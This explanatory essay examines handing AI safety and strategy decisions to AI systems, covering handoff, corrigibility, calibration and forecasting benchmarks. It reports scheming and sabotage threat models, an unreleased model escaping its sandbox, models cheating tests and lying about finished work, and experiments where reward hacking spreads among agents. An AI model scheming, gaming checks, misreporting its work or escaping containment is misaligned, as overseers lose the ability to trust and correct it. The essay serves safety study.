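# Judgment and philosophical competence in AI systems entrusted with safety decisions

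## What it means to hand safety decisions to an AI

AI safety research is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Alignment research is the part concerned with making those systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work, including designing the experiments, deciding which dangers to take seriously, and choosing when a company should train its next model. AI systems now do a growing share of it, and some researchers expect them to eventually do almost all of it. Researchers call this transfer a handoff, or sometimes deference.

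In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defines a handoff as giving AI systems three jobs. They do virtually all the work of building successors that are both more capable and better aligned. They manage risks from outside the project, such as a rival's badly aligned system, a hostile state, terrorists who misuse AI, or dangers unrelated to AI. They also make the strategic decisions, including how to divide effort between these jobs and when to build something more powerful.

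Greenblatt wants people to keep the long-run decisions about values, such as how Earth should be governed. But after a full handoff, nobody reviews most of the AI systems' work, and no safeguard would reliably stop the systems if they turned out to be seriously hostile.

In a partial handoff, people trust AI systems on some kinds of task and still decide or check others. A company might let AI systems design and run all its experiments while its staff decide strategy, until later systems are good enough at strategy too. It might also keep some monitoring that would catch milder misbehaviour, though not the worst. Greenblatt treats handoff as a spectrum, and he expects trust on particular tasks to matter well before anyone attempts a full handoff.

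In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "handoff" more narrowly. He applies it only to alignment research, and says it happens when people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. AI systems could match the best human experts without a handoff in this sense, since people could still follow the work as it came out and step in when they saw a problem.

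As of late 2026, the handover to AI is only partial. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but that no AI system could yet design and develop its own successor unaided. AI is also taking on more safety work. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, describes using AI to speed up safety research as the AI companies' main alignment strategy, with human researchers still choosing which measurements are worth improving. At least one leading company, OpenAI, says it does not want the handover to become complete, and its *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative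 to people.

### Why anyone proposes it

The plainest reason to hand safety decisions to an AI is speed. Greenblatt thinks that AI systems no cleverer than top human experts might still run more than thirty times faster, so people who had to understand and approve each result would delay the work. Carlsmith worries about AI systems speeding up the development of more powerful AI while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and few. In that case, people would run out of time to do the safety work unless there turned out to be little of it or somebody held AI capabilities back.

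AI developers find it hard to hold back while their rivals continue. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in 2026, it described the pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a company holding back on its own can fall behind. A developer that insists on human review of everything faces this risk every day.

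There is also an argument for handing off early, based on the risk of scheming. A scheming AI system pretends to share its overseers' aims so that it can gain power or avoid correction later. If such a system did safety research, it might sabotage the results or deliberately withhold good work. Carlsmith adds that it might manipulate people or copy itself out of the developer's computers. Greenblatt expects scheming, especially undetected scheming, to become more likely as systems grow more capable. He would therefore hand off to systems only slightly more capable than needed to automate safety research and strategy, and let them work out whether to build and trust anything stronger. Weaker systems are also easier to oversee and contain.

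He writes that deferring to AI systems in a rush "poses huge risks" and that more time for safety work would be far better. He thinks a rushed handoff is probably the best strategy for developers who have very little time and cannot get more, but even then he wants the systems to be wise and competent as well as free of scheming.

Greenblatt also wants the AI system to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, retraining and shutdown by the people with authority over it, and does not manipulate them. In his plan, the system follows those people's orders, is honest with them, and lets them change the document that sets out how it should behave. It also tries to prevent interference with their power to do these things, including interference from future AI systems that it builds. Corrigibility lets people reverse a handoff, but they have to see a reason to do so, and after a full handoff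 they may no longer follow the work closely enough to see one.

### Work that people can check and work that they cannot

How much trust a handoff requires depends partly on whether the task has a feedback loop, meaning a way to learn whether an answer was right soon enough to improve the next one. A programmer who tests new code gets feedback in seconds, while a government that negotiates a major treaty once in a generation has almost no feedback loop.

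Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest work to evaluate has a single score that either goes up or doesn't. Ordinary empirical science involves looser questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or whether a hypothesis fits the data, but new experiments keep constraining the answers. Mathematical results can be checked by proof. Conceptual work is research or reasoning whose quality nobody can readily check by experiment or formal proof. People can only think about it, argue and come to a view, because no answer arrives in time to help. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate, where disagreement lasts much longer than in the sciences.

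Safety research includes both empirical and conceptual work. One of his empirical examples is a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, who found that language models became notably misaligned after further training on insecure computer code. Other researchers can repeat the training and observe how the models behave. One of his conceptual examples is an analysis by Hubinger and colleagues (2019) of what they called learned optimization. They considered the possibility that training produces a system which itself searches for ways to reach some goal, and that this goal differs from the one its developers intended. Readers at the time had to judge that analysis mainly by thinking it through.

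Whether work counts as conceptual in Carlsmith's sense depends on whether a test exists by the time somebody has to rely on the answer, not on how deeply one has to think to reach it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, yet it falls outside Carlsmith's category because mathematics and observation could test it. Work can also change category, as when improved AI models let researchers test ideas about deception that began as theory.

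AI systems already do very well at safety work whose results can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten alignment failures, one at a time, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, and used its scores on public benchmarks to improve the method. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' improvements also held up on a benchmark they had not trained against and on larger models.

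That is strong evidence about failures for which a good measurement already exists. Chen and colleagues picked them partly because a benchmark, rather than a fallible human judge, can determine whether a fix works. Anthropic concedes in its own summary of the study, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), that measuring the success of alignment research, as opposed to its common failures, is "enormously challenging". Somebody also has to invent the measurements. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) classes that job as conceptual research, which he thinks is harder to automate because it gives no verifiable signal of progress.

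The usual hope for closing this gap is scalable oversight, a set of methods that use AI to help people evaluate work they could not evaluate alone. For instance, two AI systems might debate a claim before a human judge, or an AI system might break a long argument into steps small enough for a person to examine. Carlsmith considers it an open question how much these methods can achieve.

### Train a successor now, or wait six months

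Suppose a company has an AI system about as good at safety research as the best human experts. Long testing has convinced the company that the system is not scheming, and the company is right. The system honestly reports what it believes. The company's leaders ask the system whether they should train a stronger successor now or do six months of safety work first. A rival is behind them, but nobody is sure by how much.

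Companies already face decisions of this sort, and for now people make them. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Someone would still have to judge whether the evidence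 in that documentation is good enough.

A good answer to the leaders' question first needs facts. How did the current system do in its safety tests? What has the monitoring caught, and what did it miss when staff planted bad behaviour for it to find? Which safety projects could the company finish in six months with the staff and computers it has? The company can check most of these facts by rerunning tests and reading records, if it has people to spare.

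The answer also depends on forecasts of how capable the successor would be, how much six months of research would reduce the danger, and how far the rival would get in the meantime. The company can check some of these forecasts only after it has acted, and nobody will ever be able to check the others. For example, if the company waits, it will never see what would have happened if it had started at once.

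Safety decisions also require weighing risks, and waiting is not always the cautious choice. Greenblatt points out that outside dangers can sometimes make it safer overall to push capabilities beyond the level at which developers are confident of alignment, for example because only a stronger system could slow down other developers in time. People who agree on every probability may still disagree about what to do. Greenblatt imagines company leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance that AI takes over, than a 20% chance of building it with no risk of takeover. Most people would call that reckless, but an experiment could not show those leaders that they were mistaken.

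Finally, the answer depends on contested concepts. The developer wants a successor that does not manipulate people, so the system has to decide what counts as manipulation before it can judge whether six more months of work would be enough to prevent it. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith observes that brainwashing clearly counts, while emotional rhetoric is a much less clear case. Carlsmith also observes that a highly capable AI system, which can predict people's reactions far better than any teacher or advertiser, will keep meeting cases for which human practice offers little guidance.

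Even when an AI system only gives advice, how it presents the facts may determine what leaders decide. The system may foresee that they will wait if its memo opens with the chance of a catastrophe and go ahead if it opens with a rival's progress, though every sentence in both versions could be true. It can't simply ask the leaders which version is fair because, as Carlsmith notes of such cases, how it words the question could determine their answer.

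Under a partial handoff, the leaders would read the memo and decide whether to start the training run, whereas under a full handoff the system would decide and act by itself. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since Greenblatt doubts that the standard AI systems must meet would be noticeably lower if they only advised and people made the final strategic decisions. The leaders can check the facts, and scalable oversight might expose holes in the reasoning, but they cannot check the forecasts before they have to choose. Later events may never show them whether the system weighed the risks well or correctly judged what counts as manipulation.

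What qualities besides honesty must an AI system have before people can reasonably leave a safety decision to it? And how could people check for those qualities when they may lack them themselves?

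## Why honesty is not enough

The case for requiring more than honesty rests on four claims about what happens after a handoff. The AI system makes decisions that people cannot check in time. Some of those decisions are irreversible. A system with no hidden aims can still make bad decisions, and its errors pass to the successors it builds. If all four hold, a handoff could end in catastrophe even if the developer had ruled out scheming. Each claim faces a serious objection, and some of the objections narrow the argument considerably.

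### Decisions that nobody checks in time

Human checking already lags behind the work AI does. At Anthropic, Claude now writes most of the code, and human code review has become a bottleneck. METR, an outside evaluation group, tried to measure how much AI accelerates the company's research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Even this check was hard to carry out. Much of the internal evidence allowed several interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

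The gap would be far wider after a full handoff. In his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of AI copies working together for months, each perhaps fifty times as fast as a person. At that speed, one copy would do more than sixteen years of a person's work in four months.

Greenblatt accepts that a system can always ask people when it is unsure, but he expects that asking will eventually become too slow for a developer with rivals. Asking also helps only if the system recognises which questions need a human answer. If it is wrongly confident that a safety test covers the danger that matters, it has no reason to ask. If it does ask, somebody has to form a view in an afternoon on a matter that the system has studied for the equivalent of years.

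Other AI systems could do some of the checking. Anthropic found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before the code went live. Expert engineers had missed those bugs, so the review would have helped. But Anthropic could measure this only because the bugs had later caused visible problems. A bad judgement about whether a successor system is safe may cause no visible problems until that system is in use.

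So the claim about checking is nearly true by definition for a full handoff, and much weaker for a partial one. Much of the argument doesn't apply to a developer who keeps people involved in the important decisions and accepts the delay, though whether a developer can accept that delay depends on its rivals.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The most obvious irreversible mistake is to build and trust a successor that then takes power. Greenblatt also lists catastrophes that involve no takeover. An AI system that sincerely tries to help could still cause people to make hasty commitments that they cannot withdraw, or give poor advice about how to allocate resources over the very long run.

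In alignment, a mistake may be discovered only when it does serious harm. This weakens the usual answer that mistakes can be corrected later, as they are in the rest of science and engineering. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, discusses this answer using the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. Physicists of the nineteenth century widely believed in it without good evidence. The field recovered thanks to Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905, and the mistaken belief had no terrible consequences in the meantime. An overoptimistic verdict on a new AI system, however, may lead a developer to deploy it before discovering the error.

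The objection still holds for many failures. Greenblatt would not delay a handoff much over failures that somebody would surely notice and that would do no serious harm. He also thinks that a mediocre sense of which research to pursue, if still within the range of reasonable human experts, would mostly waste effort, perhaps making the work five times slower. The objection does not cover a smaller class of errors that do their damage before anyone notices them. Corrigibility is a weak defence against these, because shutting a system down does not cancel a commitment already made or recall a successor that has escaped human control.

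### How an honest system gets it wrong

Bowkis and colleagues ask how an automated safety programme could fail even without sabotage. In the plan they examine, one generation of AI agents works with human researchers to make the next generation safe. They finish with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new system, which then helps to assess the one after it.

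Two parts of that job require judgement that is hard to check. One is deciding what an experiment shows. A developer cannot safely give a powerful system a real opportunity to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how far the results apply to the case they cannot safely test.

The other is adding up the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers which each suggest that the next system is not scheming. Together they look overwhelming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. In a hypothetical case where each paper had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about 0.0006%. If all ten instead depended on one assumption with a 30% chance of being false, the chance that they would all fail together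 would be 30%. The safety assessment could therefore be badly overconfident even if every paper were honest and carefully done.

An honest system can report only the doubts it has, and training may leave it with the wrong ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when people reward research that looks right to them, the errors that survive are the ones people tend to miss. They add that AI systems may make mistakes a human reviewer would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model being tested that it is in a test.

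Human researchers also make errors and disagree about what the evidence shows, so Greenblatt regards poor judgement as an objection to any plan that relies on researchers, human or artificial. This is partly right, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons why artificial researchers could be worse. Copies of one model share their training and therefore their blind spots, whereas human researchers differ from one another. AI systems also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. Finally, people may be unable to follow the best arguments about a very advanced system.

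Their evidence is weaker than their reasoning. They cite results from two models released earlier in 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete as set, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. People caught these failures, and the lying is a failure of honesty itself. Neither figure measures how often an honest system makes an important error that everybody misses, which is very hard to measure.

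### One copy and many

A developer would normally judge an AI system by testing single copies of it, but after a handoff the developer would depend on many copies, which can behave quite differently together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to find out what happens when agents see each other cheat.

The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so every correct program failed it. They had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could be honest by submitting correct code and failing, or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

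Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In another experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, with no label marking it as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison alone is weak evidence that cheating spreads, because Vaid assigned only the planted agent to cheat. The team experiments provide stronger evidence, because several of them changed only what the record showed.

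Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and in their written reasoning they often cited the acceptance as a reason to copy. The accepted cheat also gives them a method that works when no honest method does. Neither explanation requires the agents to have a hidden aim.

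The results do not apply to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also helped, if they came early enough. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record carried no labels, but 82% did when it showed the cheat as accepted. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, which is very different from deciding when to train a successor. Vaid does establish that tests of a single copy can miss a serious problem, since the same model, under the same rule against cheating, cheated rarely in one setting and almost always in another.

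### What successors inherit

Cheating in these experiments spread between copies working at the same time. The argument for requiring more than honesty also depends on errors spreading from one generation of AI to the next. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on how this could happen. An AI agent generally prefers to build agents that share its preferences. If it starts with a distorted version of what its overseers want, the distortion may persist in its successors, or grow as each fails to pass on its preferences accurately. Anthropic also acknowledges that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors.

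Research can carry errors forward too. Suppose an AI system invents a new measure of honesty with a subtle flaw. Bowkis and colleagues point out that all later research using the measure as its target inherits the flaw. The next generation of AI systems then looks more honest than it is, and those systems help assess the generation after them.

However, successors do not always inherit their predecessors' faults. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents continued to a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose record had been empty from the start. When a new agent tackled the second problem with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A more capable successor might also notice what its predecessor missed. Anthropic allows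 for the hopeful possibility that future models will be wise enough to halt development if they cannot solve the alignment problem.

A lot depends on whether the errors shrink or grow. Suppose a line of AI systems makes ten decisions about successors, each with some chance of a grave error. The numbers below are invented, and the calculation treats the decisions as independent.

| Chance of grave error at the first decision | How the chance changes each time | Chance of at least one grave error in ten |
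|---|---|---|
| 2% | Stays the same | About 18% |
| 2% | Halves | About 4% |
| 5% | Halves | Just under 10% |
| 2% | Grows by a quarter | About 50% |

In the first row, each decision goes well with probability 0.98, so all ten go well with probability 0.98^10, or about 0.82. The third row starts with a much worse system than the first but still ends up safer, because its successors improve. In the last row, the early decisions look almost as safe as those in the first, and most of the danger comes late, when people have grown used to trusting the systems.

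### The basin of good deference

Plans for a handoff rely on something like the improving rows of that table. Greenblatt calls the condition they need a "basin of good deference", like a bowl in which a ball rolls to the bottom from any starting point inside the rim.

Christiano had earlier used the image for corrigibility. In a passage quoted in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, he reasons that an AI with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences still knows that the overseer would like that idea to improve. A corrigible AI will help improve it, so developers would only need to get "close enough" at the start.

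Greenblatt wants more from his basin than corrigibility, and the process he hopes for runs roughly as follows:

1. People hand off to a system that is corrigible and reasonably wise but has faults, including some that nobody knows about.
2. The system treats making the next handoff go well as part of its own job. It looks for its faults, develops better tests and works out whether it is safe to build a successor yet.
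3. The successor it builds is more aligned, wiser and better at managing the situation. These gains have to go beyond what ordinary capability training would bring by itself.
4. The successor does the same work with fewer faults, and so on.

Meanwhile, none of the systems must cause a catastrophe, and together they must deal with outside dangers as these arise. They must also refine the idea of corrigibility as they go, for instance by deciding what counts as manipulation by a system much smarter than people.

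If the process works, the first system only has to be good enough to find and fix more faults than it introduces. People could make up for some of its weaknesses at first, especially in strategy, and could tell it to be very cautious about building anything stronger. Greenblatt notes that such caution does not help if the system is scheming or its judgement is bad enough.

He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but is unsure how it works or how easy it is to reach. If it does not exist, people could defer to AI systems on other tasks, but not on making further deference go well. They would need to aim for something else, such as a long pause in which human researchers did the alignment work. He finds it more plausible that the basin exists but is very hard to reach. Making further deference go well is open-ended work whose results people cannot effectively check, so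 it is hard to train a system to do it or to tell whether the system has succeeded.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* makes a more pessimistic case by comparing AI development to building a cargo ship. A shipbuilder with no experience of the ocean can test her design on a lake as often as she likes and fix the leaks and drag she finds, but the tests will not show how the ship would fare in a storm after ten years of salt and wear. To prepare for that, she needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. According to the essay, AI developers lack the corresponding theory. They can fix the problems they see, but an AI system that has run many research projects, redesigned itself and reflected at length on its goals is operating in very different conditions from those they tested. Training away a visible fault may also hide evidence of a deeper one.

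In this view, a helpful system does not make the shipbuilder's method work, because the system is also guessing about most of the important changes ahead. The essay accepts the objection that every fault somebody finds and fixes improves the odds, but predicts that the gains will run out quickly once the visible faults are gone. It concludes that this route is "near guaranteed to fail".

Greenblatt, by contrast, puts the chance of success at perhaps more than 90% if the starting system is good and has a small or moderate lead, such as a month, over outside dangers. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because his assumes a good starting system and the pessimistic one concerns whether anybody can produce one by testing and fixing. Neither comes from data. The pessimistic figure rests on imagining ways a design could pass every test and still fail, and the essay admits that this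 could mislead in either direction.

In Christiano's argument, a corrigible system has a motive to improve its successors, but it may not be able to recognise an improvement. A system that trusts weak evidence too much will make the same mistake when judging whether its successor weighs evidence better, so it may sincerely report progress where there is none. This is the best reason to require wisdom and competence from the start, as well as honesty.

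### The deference-goodness tax

Keeping AI systems in the basin takes work that does not make them more powerful. Greenblatt calls this extra effort the deference-goodness tax. He expresses the research effort needed to keep a system of a given capability in the basin as a percentage of the effort needed to reach that capability. If the two are equal, the tax is 100%. It could be close to zero if researchers find methods that keep working as systems grow, or 1,000% if safety takes ten times as much effort as capability.

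In the end, the tax delays the developer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company with a fixed supply of computers needs four months to reach a certain level of capability, and that the tax is 50%. Doing the job properly then takes six months. A rival that is one month behind but avoids the tax gets there first, in five months.

The company's AI systems could gain some of the missing time, for example by helping developers coordinate, arguing for government action or giving rivals better safety methods. Greenblatt thinks a short initial lead could be enough if the systems keep gaining time as fast as they need it. He also expects the tax to fall eventually, because he thinks that work on safety and judgement benefits more from extra thinking than capability research does, and that AI lowers the cost of thinking faster than the cost of computing power.

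This could fail for two reasons. First, the tax might stay high however good the first system is, in which case a better start would not solve the problem. Second, the systems may not know how large the tax is. Greenblatt warns that if they cannot measure their own wisdom well, they may spend their time very inefficiently, working on qualities that are already adequate and neglecting others that are not. A developer in a hurry could easily accept an estimate of the tax that was too low.

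### Where the risk lies

In a footnote, Greenblatt compares the risk from honest failure with the risk from scheming. On the default path, he thinks somewhat more of the risk comes from AI systems that are not aligned, wise or competent enough than from systems that scheme, at least if developers hand off to relatively weak systems. If a developer tries hard to reduce risk, acts reasonably and has months of lead time, he thinks most of the remaining risk probably comes from scheming. Ruling out scheming is also most of the difficulty in becoming, say, 95% confident that a handoff will go well.

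Others put even more weight on honest failure. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* reports the researcher John Wentworth's view that the typical path to disaster is AI "slop" (work that looks good but isn't) rather than scheming.

These are all personal estimates, and Greenblatt's larger category, insufficient alignment, covers more than poor judgement. It also includes systems that do careless work on tasks nobody can check, without any long-term plan to deceive. His footnote therefore does not show that lack of wisdom alone is more dangerous than scheming. It does suggest that time and effort reduce the risk of honest failure more readily than the risk of scheming, which would mean that developers with less time to work on their systems' judgement face more danger from it.

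## Calibration and strategic judgment

Suppose an honest AI system tells a company's leaders that its planned successor is 90% likely to be safe. The leaders then know what the system believes, but not how far to rely on it. One way to find out is to check how many of the claims it made with 90% confidence came true. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 90% of those claims should have come true, along with about 70% of the claims it made with 70% confidence and about 30% of those it made with 30% confidence. An honest system can still be badly calibrated, because the confidence it sincerely reports may be too high or too low.

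### Scoring forecasts

A common measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the mean squared difference between the forecasts, given as probabilities between 0 and 1, and the outcomes, recorded as 1 if the claim turned out true and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

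Suppose an AI system makes ten claims at 90% confidence and seven are true. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The total is 2.50, so the average, called the Brier score, is 0.25. The system was right about most of its claims but did no better than if it had said 50% every time. Stating 70% confidence in the same claims would have improved its score to 0.21.

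More generally, if a forecaster gives every claim the probability p and a fraction f of the claims are true, the score is (p − f)² + f(1 − f). The first term is the penalty for poor calibration. With p = 0.9 and f = 0.7, it is 0.04. The second term is 0.21, and changing p doesn't affect it. To score below 0.21, the forecaster has to tell the true claims from the false ones.

Calibration alone is not judgment, because a forecaster can be calibrated simply by repeating the base rate, meaning how often things of that kind happen. If seven in ten of a company's safety measures work, an adviser who gives every new measure a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help leaders choose between them. If a second adviser is certain that five of the ten will work and gives each of the others a 40% chance, and all of the first five and two of the others work, that adviser is also calibrated. But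 the second adviser has a better Brier score (0.12 rather than 0.21, where lower is better), and the leaders know which measures to rely on.

A good Brier score can hide a dangerous weakness, because every question counts equally. A system that forecasts well on a thousand routine questions but is badly overconfident about one successor will still have an excellent average. The company could not easily check the system's calibration on decisions about successors alone, since it may face only a handful of them. Even a forecaster whose 90% claims come true nine times in ten will get seven or fewer right in about 7% of batches of ten such claims.

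### Wisdom as thinking about one's own thinking

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) describe another part of good judgment, wisdom, drawing mostly on research on people. They think wisdom is for problems that analysis cannot solve. The values at stake may have no common scale. The situation may keep changing or lie far outside anyone's experience, so that nobody can assign probabilities. Or finding the best answer may take more computation than anybody has. Deciding whether to train a successor now or wait six months involves at least the first two difficulties.

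People approach such problems with rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold, and formal methods such as risk scores. These often conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sensible, but they give opposite advice to a company with a rival close behind. Johnson and colleagues argue that wisdom depends heavily on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. A wise person notices what information is missing, decides which method to trust when two disagree, and checks whether the result makes sense before acting on it.

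One of their examples is a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague about a patient. She recognises that she does not understand the symptoms, which is intellectual humility. She asks the colleague because he knows the patient's history better, which is perspective-seeking. She also considers whether something unusual about this patient makes the colleague's experience less relevant, which is context adaptability. She adopts his view in the end.

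An AI system assessing its successor would need the same habits. When it reads the ten reassuring papers that all rely on one theory, it should notice the shared assumption and look for the best argument against it.

Such habits are much harder to measure than calibration. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving AI systems detailed dilemmas, including some that AI agents might face, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Experts would score the answers on criteria fixed in advance. They would have to score the reasoning as well as the decision, because a foolish decision can turn out well. The results would depend on the experts' wisdom and on whether the reasoning a system writes down led to its decision. The paper cites evidence that models often make up such explanations afterwards.

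The paper accepts that no advance test can replace real-world experience, so it recommends that AI enter human institutions slowly. A developer that hands off in a rush would not have that protection. The paper also offers the speculative hope that wise AI systems would care about the common good, since people who reason wisely tend to be more cooperative. But a system could be humble about its knowledge, consult widely and choose its methods carefully in order to scheme better.

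### Guessing when the answer is unknown

The easiest of these qualities to test is whether a system knows the limits of its knowledge. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models can decline to answer. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly.

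Rates differ widely among leading models. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one model answered a larger share of questions correctly.

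A model can have a high rate and still usually be right. One that answered 99 out of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the last would have a rate of 100%. The figures below show approximate results over 100 questions, based on the scores that Artificial Analysis published.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
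| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives the most correct answers of the three models and also by far the most wrong ones. Which model is best depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Someone who can check every answer might prefer Opus, while someone who has to act on answers without checking them has good reason to prefer Argon, even though it gives no answer half the time.

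The test does not measure calibration directly, because the models' answers don't include probabilities. But it does show that more knowledgeable models aren't necessarily more restrained, perhaps because training can reward guessing more than admitting ignorance.

Factual recall is only a small part of judgment. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent and very unwise. He finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, though he reports that most feedback from other users was also negative.

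### AI against expert forecasters

Forecasting contests test something closer to the judgment that leaders need, because the answers do not exist yet. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has compared AI bots with experienced human forecasters since 2024. The bots typically search for news, pass what they find to one or more language models, and return a probability.

In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots made forecasts on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters made forecasts on 99 of them. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by the middle of March. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus took the ten bots that had done best on the questions the professionals did not forecast and combined their forecasts into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It combined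 the professionals' forecasts in the same way.

The comparison uses the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what actually happened, not Brier scores. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score roughly −20 if they gave 57% to something that happened and the professionals gave it 70%.

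Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published the latest scores on December 1.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

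The bots showed no steady improvement through the first four tournaments, then nearly caught up with the professionals in the summer, when the professionals' lead was so small that it could easily be luck. The professionals still did better as individuals. The four best forecasters that summer were all human, as were six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

When Wilson combined the forecasts of all 274 bots instead of just the best ten, the score fell to −12.08. The bots were different programs of very uneven quality, so the result does not show what many copies of one good system would achieve. But it does suggest that a developer can't make up for weak judgment just by averaging more weak forecasts.

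The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports a similar result from comparing AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in performance. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms.

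There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Questions from prediction platforms also come with an existing forecast from other people, and a system that sees it can score well by staying close to it, much as the useless adviser earlier did by repeating the base rate.

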